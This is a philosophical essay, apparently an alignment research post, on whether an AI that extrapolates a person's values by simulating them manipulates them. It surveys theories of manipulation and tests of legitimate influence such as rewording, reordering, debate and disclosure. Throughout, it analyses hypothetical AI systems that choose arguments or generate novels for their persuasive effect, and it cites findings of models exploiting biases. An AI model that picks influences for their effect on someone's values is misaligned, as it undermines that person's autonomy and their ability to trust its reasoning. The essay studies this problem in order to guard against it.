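Errors need not build up like this. If the simulated Fred wrongly rejects a good argument in year three, he may meet it again in year thirty and accept it. If reflection leads people to the same values from many starting points, small mistakes along the way hardly matter. But this convergence is an assumption, and experiments on simulated people can't confirm it, because a model biased towards certain answers would also lead everyone to the same values. Yudkowsky's precaution of measuring spread, meaning how much the simulated outcomes differ from one another, has the same weakness,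 because a bias that affects all the outcomes in the same way leaves the spread unchanged.

For a longer test, an extrapolator could simulate people from 1950 using only their letters and diaries, and researchers could compare the results with what those people believed in 1990. Later writing reveals how public opinion changed, so any language model used would need to be trained only on older texts. Even then, the test would show whether the model could predict how beliefs change over forty years of ordinary life, under influences such as illness, fashion and forgetting. The idealization is supposed to remove some of these influences.

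Yudkowsky's general safety rule is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". An extrapolator could follow this rule by simulating only what researchers have checked, which at present is how people react to a few comments or a short conversation. It could then tell Fred which box holds the diamond, but it couldn't give him the years-long crash course.

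## What makes influence manipulative when nobody intends to manipulate?

Suppose the simulation of Fred is perfect, so any argument that moves the simulated Fred would move the real one in the same way. To find stable values, his extrapolator tries thousands of arguments on copies of him and keeps the ones that leave him most settled, whatever he settles on. It tells no lies and favours no conclusion. The argument it finally uses happens to be sound (valid, with true premises).

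A friend who chose arguments this way would seem manipulative, because he would care about their effect on Fred and not about whether they were good arguments. An AI that has no intentions toward Fred is a harder case. Philosophers have mostly defined manipulation with intentional manipulators in mind, and their definitions lead to different conclusions when nobody intends to manipulate.

### Getting around someone's reason

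The philosopher Moti Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* against the popular view that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert a person's ability to reason, though he grants that it fits some cases very well. In one, taken from Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They make her love work and remove the values that were holding her back, and her reasoning plays no part in the change.

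Many manipulators need their victims to reason. Gorin imagines a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The tactic works only if the voters infer that he is like them, so he has not bypassed their reasoning.

Defenders of the view can answer that he subverted it instead. Subversion can mean putting people in a state where they can't think clearly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law that increases their own power. It can also mean exploiting an existing flaw. Gorin describes a doctor whose 90-year-old patient demands a treatment that he thinks would be wasted on her. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she turns it down.

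If we drop the word "intentionally", we can apply this account to the extrapolator by looking only at how the winning argument affects Fred's reasoning, without knowing the extrapolator's motives. If the search had found a trick of wording like the doctor's, the extrapolator would have subverted Fred's reasoning. But the search found a sound argument, which Fred understood and thought through, so on this account the extrapolator did not manipulate him.

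A stricter version would treat every non-rational influence as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, points out that this would include dressing up for a job interview. It would also include asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do, as much ordinary moral persuasion does.

### Hidden influence and trickery

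Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the victim is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The doctor's patient is a good example because she doesn't notice that the wording determined her decision.

The philosopher Michael Klenk disagrees. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he gives several examples of manipulation that the victim can clearly see. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Zaire, an expert in online advertising, knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She had no plans for children, but the advertisements make her doubt her decision anyway.

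Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence, when it should depend on what the influencer does. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the salesman did not manipulate the buyer, although he behaved just as he would have with a less alert customer. Defenders could say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but Susser and his co-authors reject this, and it would make intention necessary again.

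The simulated Fred doesn't know that anyone is choosing what he hears, and he can't easily find out. On the hidden-influence account, the extrapolator therefore manipulates him with everything it teaches him, including which box holds the diamond. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) notes a similar problem for AI writing. If an influence is manipulative whenever people don't know how it was produced, any unlabeled AI output would be manipulative.

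The extrapolator could avoid the charge of manipulation by telling Fred how it chooses its arguments. But if the same argument then persuaded him just as much, the extrapolator's influence would no longer count as manipulative, even though his reasons would be no better than before.

In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery. On his view, to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something less relevant. Iago manipulates Othello by filling him with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

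Nagging is a counterexample, because a teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone hides nothing and need not cause any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle answered in 2025 that this kind of pressure leads to a different mistake, giving in against one's better judgement.

For an extrapolator, it matters whose ideals count. Noggle's original version used the influencer's own ideals. An AI can't try to make Fred's emotions fall short of its ideals if it has no opinion about which emotions are fitting, or if it sincerely believes a mistaken ethical theory. Jason Hanna uses objective standards instead, which would let us judge whether the influence is manipulative whatever the AI believes. But these standards require someone to know which desires are faulty. We can often tell whether the avenger has false beliefs about the Capulets, but whether the desire for revenge is itself faulty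 is the sort of question that the extrapolation was supposed to help answer.

### Can someone manipulate with sound arguments?

Gorin's main argument starts from a remark by the philosopher Claudia Mills, who thinks manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Mills also says that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works best, and will then have nothing to disguise.

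In his first example, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to continue it. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James did not cloud Jacques's judgement or exploit a bias, and Jacques acted rationally given what he believed.

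A defender of the older view can reply that Jacques was wrong to think that life without God is not worth living. If the purpose of reason is to guide us towards what we really have reason to do, then James did subvert it by exploiting this error. So Gorin needs cases in which the victims end up doing what they have good reason to do, and he offers two.

In the first case, a speaker plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read the speaker's journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. Yet you reasoned well throughout, and you even had good reason to trust him, because he was never going to tell the lie that would have made him untrustworthy.

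In the second case, a presidential candidate, Green, cares only about global warming, but she can't win on that issue. She finds out which other policies are most popular, argues persuasively for them and wins. She then pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies were also the right ones, so people who voted for her because of them had good reasons. He still thinks she manipulated them.

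If Gorin is right, checking that an argument is sound can't rule out manipulation by whoever offered it. This would apply to an AI that extrapolates human values carefully as much as to a dishonest politician.

One reply is that the pretence in these cases is manipulative, not the arguments. You believed the speaker was honest, and Green's voters believed she cared about her platform. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, which fits both examples. Breakey's account of rational manipulation could also explain Green's case, since Green seems to have played down something her voters would have wanted to know.

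Gorin does have a case of manipulation without pretence. An employee wants a promotion, and his rival is a recovering alcoholic. Without hiding his aim, he drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and praises drunkenness until she relapses. This is a good counterexample to the claim that all manipulation involves deceit, but it is much weaker evidence that someone can manipulate with sound arguments alone, because he exploits her craving for alcohol. Suppose Green had announced that she was defending the popular policies only to get elected, and had then given the same sound arguments. Many people would find her cynical, but they probably wouldn't call the arguments manipulative.

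A different reply accepts that the speaker manipulated you but denies that this discredits what you learned. Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and says his account covers only the former. Suppose the speaker had shown Fred a crack in his canoe. After reading the journal, Fred should trust the speaker less but still mend the canoe. Although his decision to mend it was partly a product of manipulation, as Gorin would say, it was still a good decision.

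This reply seems right about the canoe, because Fred can look at the crack himself. If he had accepted a premise only because he trusted the speaker, the journal would give him a reason to reconsider. Moral premises are often more like those we accept on trust, because we can't check them by looking.

### Choosing arguments for their effect

If sound arguments can manipulate, a definition of manipulation has to include how the influencer chose them. Gorin proposes, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". Gorin's working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, explains the idea by contrasting manipulation with honest argument. Someone arguing honestly who notices halfway through that their argument is unsound will usually stop, even if the listener accepts it, while a manipulator will carry on.

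In one of Gorin's examples, Carlos tells his boss that her reorganization of the company was brilliant. He believes this, and it happens to be true, but he would have said the same if he had thought the reorganization incompetent, because he wants her to like him after a poor performance review.

Defence lawyers are a problem for the account. A lawyer who presents a sound alibi might have presented a shaky one just as readily if that was all the client had. The jury knows this, and few people would say the lawyer manipulated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general difficulty that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral and self-interested ones, and someone has to specify which kind the influence should track.

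For the extrapolator, we again have to remove a reference to intention, here the word "deliberately". We can then ask whether it would have dropped its argument if the argument had been unsound. It has no rule against unsound arguments, but Fred may resist them. If bad arguments never settled him, the extrapolator would drop them because they didn't work, and its choices would track reasons as well as Fred does. If he falls for bad arguments half the time, its choices will track reasons much less well. So the verdict is a matter of degree and depends on how easily Fred is fooled.

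Klenk's account concerns why the influencer chose a particular method. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. He first called this disregard carelessness, but later dropped the word because, he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care.

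A meditation app illustrates this definition. It sends users reminders to be mindful, which may well show them a reason to take a break. The designers are not manipulating anyone if they chose the reminders for that purpose, but they are if they chose them only to increase use of the app and would have sent them even if the reminders showed users no such reason.

The extrapolator fits this definition too. It chose an argument because that argument settled Fred, and it would have accepted an equally effective one that contained no reasons. This is true even if Fred is so sensible that only sound arguments settle him.

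One objection is that the definition covers too much. Parents who distract a toddler from a plug socket often don't care whether they reveal any reasons, and neither do most people who sell things. Klenk accepts that these cases count as manipulation, and allows that coercion may too, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. His position is consistent, but it makes a verdict of manipulation less useful. We can know that an extrapolator manipulated Fred in this broad sense and still not know whether to discard Fred's new values.

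Even if the extrapolator had to choose some argument, and every choice would have influenced Fred, that does not justify choosing an argument for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how options are presented, with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

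### Whose intention, and whose mind?

Some philosophers have loosened the requirement that manipulators intend to manipulate. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that a person aims to get their way and is reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to.

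An AI may lack even an unconscious motive but still optimize for something. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* uses this to argue that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional. A video recommender influences its users in a direction set by what it optimizes for, whereas a very tall stranger affects a nervous person by accident. If we read Klenk's "aim" this way, his definition applies directly to the extrapolator. Otherwise, we could trace the fault to the extrapolator's designers, who did not take enough care over how it would choose.

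The table shows what each account requires and how it classifies a sound argument that the extrapolator chose for its effect. We apply each account without any requirement of a human-like intention.

| Account | Intention in the original version | Does the victim's awareness matter? | Did the extrapolator manipulate Fred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | To bypass or subvert | No | No |
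| Hidden influence | None stated | Yes | Yes, unless he could easily discover how it chooses |
| Trickery | To induce a fault | No | Only if his new desires or emotions are faulty |
| Failing to track reasons | To ignore reasons | No | More so the more easily bad arguments persuade him |
| Indifference | To have some effect | No | Yes |

Every account in the table also applies only when someone is influenced. If the extrapolator only predicts Fred's reactions, without simulating a mind that has them, nobody hears the arguments, so there is nobody to manipulate. Yet the extrapolator may still act on values that Fred would have reached only through manipulation. The simplest fix is to ask whether the same treatment would have manipulated the real Fred.

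That repair works less well for Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. The terms are fairly familiar for friends, doctors and salespeople, but nobody has yet settled what a person may expect from an AI that extrapolates their values.

### Definitions in AI research

AI researchers often contrast appeals to reason with the exploitation of weaknesses. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues warned that language models might learn to exploit people's cognitive biases. They chose a broad definition of manipulation for safety, but admitted that it might be too broad. Klenk agrees that it might be, and criticizes another early survey, by Weidinger and colleagues, for not properly separating manipulation from deception. More recently, Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt when they measured manipulation by Gemini.

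This contrast works for many conversations, such as one in which a chatbot frightens people into buying supplements. But a sound argument that an AI picked for its effect has a feature from each side. It appeals to Fred's reason by giving him true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The AI also used it as a lever, since it searched for whatever would move him and would have used a weakness if that had worked better. Someone who reads only the conversation will find no fear, guilt or falsehood and will classify it as rational persuasion, while the record of the search will show a program looking for whatever works on Fred.

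So researchers can't settle the matter by inspecting the argument more closely. They would need to know which alternatives the AI rejected and what it scored them on. This is easier to find out about an AI than about Carlos. Developers can repeatedly have the AI choose between a sound argument and an equally persuasive unsound one, and see whether it prefers the sound one. They can do this for questions about canoes or feuds, but for disputed questions of value they still lack agreed labels for which arguments are sound.

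### Who put the novel in the library?

The egoist novel contains no falsehoods. It works partly through imagination and feeling, but so does asking someone to put themselves in another person's place. If that were enough to make the novel manipulative, much persuasion in favour of altruism would be manipulative too. On the trickery account, the novel is suspect if the desires it produces are faulty, but the altruist and the egoist disagree about whether they are.

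On Klenk's account, whether anyone acted manipulatively depends on the book's history. If the novelist believed in egoism and wrote the book to show readers why, and the extrapolator included it because it seemed to contain reasons worth considering, then neither acted manipulatively. If the extrapolator instead generated a billion novels and kept this one because it unsettled altruists more than any other, then the extrapolator acted manipulatively, even if the text is the same word for word and converts the reader on the same page.

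An extrapolator that leaves the novel out because readers tend to stop being altruists is also choosing for effect, but one that leaves it out because it judges that the book offers no real reasons is not, even if that judgement is wrong. Klenk requires only that the influencer care about revealing reasons, so a sincere extrapolator with a mistaken view of what counts as a reason would not count as manipulative on Klenk's account.

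His account therefore gives designers a workable rule: the extrapolator should choose material for the reasons it offers, not for the values it leads to. The account helps much less in judging a conversion that has already happened. Two readers could have the same thoughts and arrive at the same egoism, one after reading a copy from the sincere novelist and the other after reading a copy from the search. If only the first reader's new values should count, the reason can't be anything either of them read or thought.

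## Can the way an argument works show that it is legitimate?

An extrapolator might have the egoist novel but no record of who wrote it or why. It could still give copies of the same simulated reader a version with the opposite moral, a plain summary, or the novel followed by a strong reply, and see which copies become egoists. These tests examine only how an influence works, so the extrapolator doesn't need to define manipulation or know the author's motives.

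### Swapping the conclusion

Carlsmith discusses one such test, which he credits to a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman. It counts against a method of influence if the method would have worked equally well for a different or opposite conclusion. We can call this property content-independence. The extrapolator can check for it by using the same method to promote a different conclusion to a fresh copy of the person. If a spiral of pixels can make Fred favour war as easily as peace, his favouring peace after looking at it has nothing to do with the merits of peace.

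Bare repetition, which Moore and colleagues' simulated listeners found so persuasive, also fails the test, because anyone can repeat a claim or its denial. Conversations with GPT-4o come close to failing too, since Costello and colleagues found that the model moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. But GPT-4o used different arguments for each side, and many of its arguments against the theories may have been sound. The result shows only that when people change their minds after such a conversation, this is weak evidence that they have learned something.

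Applied strictly, the test would reject ordinary testimony. When a friend tells Fred that the diamond is in box B, Fred believes her, but he would have believed her just as readily if she had said box A. We could fix this by including how the friend chose what to say. She looked in the boxes, so she would have said "A" only if the diamond had been in A. With a moral adviser, we would have to ask whether she would have given the opposite advice if the opposite had been right. But on a subjectivist view, there is no independent fact about what is right for her advice to depend on.

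Carlsmith raises two difficulties of his own. First, people become attached to their families and home towns through a partly content-independent process, since someone who had grown up elsewhere would have become attached to a different town. Yet few people think they love their home town by mistake. Second, people usually object that such processes don't track the truth, but that objection again depends on there being a truth to track.

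His other difficulty is that some harmful ideas may work because of their content. For example, someone who accepts that nothing matters may see no point in looking for objections, which shields the claim from criticism. Believing the opposite, that many things matter, gives people a reason to keep checking. Swapping the conclusion would therefore destroy the effect, so the claim that nothing matters would pass the test.

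### The bliss machine

Carlsmith, again following a suggestion from Shulman, imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good. Its reward signals are very strong, but they are the same in kind as those from travel, fine food or romantic love. You care more about other things than about pleasure, and you learn that the machine would change your mind too.

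If the extrapolator puts the simulated you into the machine, it may be giving you an addiction you will be glad to have, but if it keeps you out, it may be hiding from you how good the experience is.

Whether the machine's influence is content-independent depends on how we describe its method. If the method is "strong reward signals", engineers could attach the same signals to chess or to stacking bricks, and the machine fails the test. If the method is "letting people find out what bliss is like", engineers could not substitute another conclusion, and the machine passes. The first description seems more natural, but it would also count against falling in love.

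Yudkowsky considers a similar case in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article co-written by crazy88. A version of Yudkowsky who was addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but Yudkowsky doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather have his present values judge the experience, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later. This answer works for heroin but is less convincing for someone who has never loved a child, whose present values may give too little weight to something they can't yet imagine.

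### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a much fuller test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, but it is an idealized procedure, not a treatment that therapists offer. Sennett sets out its conditions in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, "in an ideally vivid way" and at an appropriate time. The procedure excludes any influence from anyone's prestige or from evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced states such as relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or result from it.

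An extrapolator could run the procedure on the avenger. It would present the facts about what feuds do to families repeatedly and as vividly as possible, when the avenger was able to take them in. It would leave out the grandmother, whose standing in the family lends force to whatever she says, and avoid words such as "honour" and "murderer". If the desire for revenge faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

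His exclusions cover many of the ways a persuader can enter an extrapolation process. A warm, trusted adviser can no longer give an argument extra weight, and a father can't use guilt to keep his daughter away from New York. The bliss machine would probably be excluded as a teacher, because it works through reward and induced feeling, though the extrapolator could still describe it.

But a desire can pass this procedure just because facts can't change it. Brandt accepts that some desires are learned so firmly in childhood that no facts will change them, and he counts these as rational. Sennett objects that this could include an alcoholic's craving for drink after he has lost his job, his family and his friends because of it. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that the procedure doesn't affect. This would at least stop an extrapolator from reporting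 the craving as a considered value. It might also put Fred's love of his home town in the same category, since the facts may not affect that either.

Sennett also doubts that the procedure relies only on facts and logic. Fred needs to hear only once that the diamond is in box B, so it is hard to see why a proper response to the facts about feuds would require thirty hearings. Brandt took the idea from therapies that changed people's desires, but many of them combined information with relaxation or hypnosis, and it is unclear whether the information would work alone. Drugs and conditioning change desires too. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* similarly argues, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation and so separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational from irrational ones.

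To check whether repetition alone is responsible, the extrapolator could show a second copy of the avenger thirty facts about shipbuilding, and a third copy thirty facts about the harm that unpunished murders do. If the desire for revenge fades equally in all the copies, the content of the facts didn't cause the change.

Vividness is harder to control for. Miyazono discusses the philosopher Neil Sinhababu's view that representing something vividly increases the effects of a person's desires about it. On this view, seeing Facebook makes someone who wants to use it more likely to do so. If that is right, vivid facts can strengthen whichever desire they concern. A vivid picture of the Capulets' orphans would make the avenger more merciful, and an equally vivid picture of the brother's body would make the avenger less merciful.

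Evidence about the size of such effects is mixed. *Beyond the Obvious* reports that vivid information carries disproportionate weight in people's judgements, but an influential 1982 review by Taylor and Thompson found little support for a general effect. Researchers may also be using "vividness" to mean more than one thing. In *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, Langkau separates vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences, and thinks that the latter help explain how people engage emotionally with fiction. A photograph of the orphans might give people a vivid mental image without the imaginative experience that a novel could provide.

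Brandt answers that people should try to represent all outcomes as vividly and equally as possible. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes his admission that finite minds can't fully manage this. A larger simulated mind might, but someone would still have to choose how to represent each fact to it.

### The professor's commute

Brandt gives the example of a Harvard professor who has been offered a post in Los Angeles. He recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the answer may depend on how the professor represents the facts, because the same facts can move people differently when represented differently.

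Suppose the new post involves driving for 45 minutes each way, 240 days a year. That makes 360 hours a year, or 15 24-hour days. The professor might not mind a 45-minute drive but be appalled at spending 15 days a year in the car. Film of the drive could have a different effect again, depending on whether it showed heavy traffic or a sunset. The professor might therefore prefer Los Angeles after one course of cognitive psychotherapy and Harvard after another, even if both covered the same facts with the same care.

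Brandt could say that one representation is ideal, but he would need a reason for choosing it. He can't choose the one that leads to the preference the professor ought to have, because the procedure was supposed to identify that preference.

### Rewording

Since no single representation has special standing, the extrapolator could try many and trust only the changes of mind that nearly all of them produce. To vary the wording, it could have several writers independently restate an argument, then give each version to a fresh copy of the simulated person.

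This seems more realistic than looking for a neutral version. As Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note in a review of framing research, every message has to take some form, and people can always describe the same event in many ways. Lawyers learn to take advantage of this. *Effective statement of the facts; how to use the atmospheric trimmings*, a section of an American legal manual, advises them to present the facts with complete accuracy while squeezing out "the last drop of advantage".

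A rewording test would flag the doctor in Gorin's example, who told his patient a treatment's death rate but not its survival rate. The extrapolator can then show the patient both rates, let her see that they are equivalent, and ask her to decide again.

That remedy works because the equivalence of the two statements can be checked by arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether two moral descriptions are equivalent. One writer might describe the avenger's plan as "justice for a brother" and another as "killing a man for his surname". If these move the avenger differently, he may be responding to more than the wording, because the two phrases make different moral claims. Deciding whether a rewording preserves an argument's meaning can require taking a position on the question the argument is supposed to settle.

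Rewording also misses the effects of selection. The five favourable reports about the Capulets would be just as misleading in other words.

An extrapolator that requires an argument to persuade people in every version can reject a sound argument that they understand in only one form. In one puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let you switch. Switching wins whenever your first choice was wrong, which is two times out of three. Many people refuse to believe this, but the same reasoning persuades many more people when there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98.

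### Reordering

An extrapolator that runs the process in many random orders can still miss a rare order that matters. If 100 random orders of ten arguments all lead to the same endpoint, the extrapolator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of orders lead elsewhere. But 3% of the possible orders is more than 100,000. The result is therefore good evidence about a typical order, but much weaker evidence about one that somebody searched for. For the extrapolation itself, the extrapolator should use a random order, not one it has picked.

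Shuffling the order would show the effect of hearing the grandmother before the philosopher, but it would also disrupt material that needs to come in a particular order. A student who sees the last step of a proof before the first will probably learn nothing from it, and that isn't a flaw in the proof. The extrapolator could shuffle only the parts that don't depend on one another. It would then have to decide which parts those are. For example, the grandmother would say that someone needs to understand what loyalty means to a family before hearing that such feelings evolved, and the extrapolator would have to judge whether that is true.

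Some influences may win out whatever order a person encounters them in. Carlsmith imagines an idea that is in some sense wrong but takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. An extrapolator that relied on shuffling the order would find perfect agreement and report that idea with great confidence.

### Living each life and forgetting the others

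Experiences are harder to shuffle than arguments because each one changes the person who has the next. In a 1994 paper, Sobel examined the amnesia model, which he thought the most plausible way around this. As crazy88 and a co-author describe it, the idealized person lives one possible life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and so on. At the end, the person regains all the memories and compares the lives.

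The avenger could live through twenty years of feuding and then, with no memory of it, through twenty years of peace, so that neither life would affect the experience of the other. If Sobel is right that people must experience some lives to judge them, something like this may be the only fair way to compare the two.

Sobel argues that the last step fails. The avenger lived through the feud as someone who knew nothing else. Suddenly remembering it alongside a peaceful life may be nothing like having lived it. The person who makes the final comparison has an outlook that nobody had during either life, and may be unable to judge the two lives properly from that outlook. The process might also drive the person insane. If the extrapolator uses a version of the avenger who would stay sane, that version may be too unlike the avenger to speak for them.

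Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations idealization removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Peace may be precious to the avenger partly because the avenger doesn't know how long it will last.

The model also leaves some room for order effects, because the memories have to return either in some sequence or all at once to a mind that may not attend to them equally. The bliss machine would still be a problem too, since a remembered life in the machine might outweigh a remembered life of friendship because the reward signals were stronger, which is what we wanted to guard against.

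Gwern's outline of the paper, *Against utilitarianism*, replies that Sobel asks too much of the judge. It rejects his assumption that the judge must never be mistaken, and treats the threat of insanity as a human weakness that a sufficiently powerful judge need not share. The first reply seems better for an extrapolator than for a philosopher trying to define what is good for someone. Crazy88 and the co-author point out that CEV needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. They describe an alternative in which separate copies each live one life, then vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. No copy has to forget anything, but each may misjudge the lives it hasn't lived.

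A reader of Gwern's outline suggests that when some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. An extrapolator could honestly report that result. It may be the right answer, even though it would be of little help to an avenger who has to decide soon.

### Adding an opponent

An extrapolator could also test each argument that changed the simulated person's mind by letting an equally skilled opponent reply, with the same time and access to evidence, and seeing whether the change survived. Unlike rewording, this would catch one-sided selection of evidence, because the opponent could produce the missing reports about the Capulets.

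Advocates can be better matched for skill on other questions that have known answers than on the question at issue. If one side still wins most of the time on the question at issue, the difference probably comes from the case and not from the advocate. If "equally skilled" instead meant that each side persuades the listener equally often on that same question, every contest would be a draw by definition and the test would show nothing.

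It need not come from the merits of the case, though. People may accept a conclusion more easily because it flatters them or requires nothing of them, and matching the advocates' skill won't remove that advantage. The test can also reject good arguments, because an opponent can raise a doubt about a long proof in one sentence and the reply may take a week. The experiments in which debate helped people find the right answer are encouraging, but a whole system built on opposition raises further design problems.

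### Telling the person how it was done

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its AI to behave. It says Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects that they would be upset to find out.

This is a sensible rule for conversations. It would stop a chatbot from using someone's loneliness to win an argument, because neither party would be happy to have that disclosed. As a test of legitimacy, it can err in both directions. An AI that sincerely believes a mistaken ethical theory could describe its methods without discomfort. And people can be upset to learn of influences that did them no wrong, such as their friends meeting beforehand to agree on how to talk to them about their drinking.

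In a stricter version, an extrapolator could tell the simulated Fred, "I tried a thousand arguments on copies of you and kept this one because it settled you best", and then ask whether he still accepts the argument. He might well drop it if he had accepted it because it seemed to be everyone's considered opinion, but if it was about the crack in his canoe, he would look at the crack and mend it anyway.

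Disclosure also handles the home town example better than swapping the conclusion does. Fred can learn that he would have loved another town just as much if he had been born there, and still love his own.

The disclosure has to be specific. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful, but Claude's wrong answers still misled many of them. The disclosure also has to come at the right time. A warning beforehand may put Fred on guard against sound arguments as well as unsound ones, but an explanation afterwards comes when the argument has already changed him. If the extrapolator tells a new egoist that it generated a billion novels and kept the one that unsettled altruists most, the egoist can reply that a novel that showed altruists the truth would have unsettled them too.

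### The novel under every test

The table applies the tests to the egoist novel. Carlsmith's description leaves some of the book's effects open, so several results are conditional.

| Test | Does the novel pass? | Why the dispute continues |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the conclusion | Yes, if the same techniques sell altruism less well | Harmful ideas can also depend on their content |
| Brandt's procedure | Probably not, if it relies on evaluative language | Most novels in praise of altruism would fail too |
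| Reword | Not if a plain summary converts few readers | The summary may have lost something worth understanding |
| Reorder | Yes, if it converts people whatever they read before or after | A bad idea might win in every order |
| Amnesia | Yes, if someone who remembers both lives prefers the egoist's | That person's outlook belongs to neither life |
| Add an opponent | Only if readers stay egoists after an equally good reply | Egoism may win because it asks less of people |
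| Disclose | Yes, if readers stay egoists after learning how it was chosen | Egoists may have no objection to how they became egoists |

The tests could easily give mixed results, and they provide no way of weighing one against another. An altruist might put most weight on Brandt's procedure and an egoist on the opponent, each for reasons that sound impartial.

### Robust and wrong

Passing every test would show only that the conversion does not depend on the features the extrapolator varied. Suppose the extrapolator tested a medieval scholar who believes that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. It could reorder his books, paraphrase them, explain how his teachers chose them, and give him an equally learned opponent who had never tried dropping two stones together. His false belief might survive all of this, because the tests would change the presentation without correcting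 the mistake that everyone shared.

An argument that exploits a universal human bias could survive in the same way. It would work on every copy of the person, in any order and in most wordings, and a human-like opponent might see nothing to object to.

The less often bad arguments pass, the more strongly a pass suggests that an argument is good. If good arguments pass four times in five and bad ones once in five, a pass raises the odds that an argument is good from even to 4 to 1. If both pass equally often, a pass is no evidence either way. Researchers could measure these rates on quiz questions, but not on questions like what the avenger owes a dead brother. Bad arguments would also pass more often if the extrapolator started searching for arguments that pass.

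A subjectivist might reply that if Fred's altruism would survive the arguments in every order and wording, and from every opponent, then altruism is what he really values, and there is no further fact for the tests to miss. This position is coherent, but the tests then help define Fred's values instead of providing evidence about them, so somebody has to explain why his values must pass these tests and not others. For example, a skilled enough opponent might talk Fred out of loving his home town by describing a better one, but Fred could reasonably say that he never meant his love of the place to depend on winning that argument.

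## Can the person being simulated decide which influences count?

Fred could protect his love of his home town by saying beforehand that no debate about it should count. If he can do this for one influence, perhaps he can do it for all of them, and the extrapolator won't need a general theory of legitimate influence. But it still has to choose which version of Fred to consult. It could ask the present Fred before the process starts, or the changed Fred after it ends. It could also have each successive Fred approve the next small change, or give the simulated Fred control over the process while it runs.

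These Freds may disagree, as people's earlier and later selves often do. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes decisions where a person's preferences when they act differ from the ones they had beforehand. His examples include smoking, gambling, procrastinating and diving off a high board. Most of us side with the earlier self who wanted not to smoke. The diving case is less clear, because someone who planned to dive and then freezes at the top may have lost their nerve, or may have only just learned how high the board is.

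The extrapolator could try to combine the wishes of every version of Fred, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it is hard to say how much weight past, present and future selves should get. If every simulated year counted equally, the present Fred would get about a thousandth of the weight in a process that covered a thousand years.

### Permission in advance

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives the present Fred a say in how he is extrapolated. Yudkowsky puts it early in the order of evaluation, so the process checks whether Fred wants a certain desire included in his volition before working out what that volition is. He wrote the clause about desires and parts of a personality, but we can extend it to influences.

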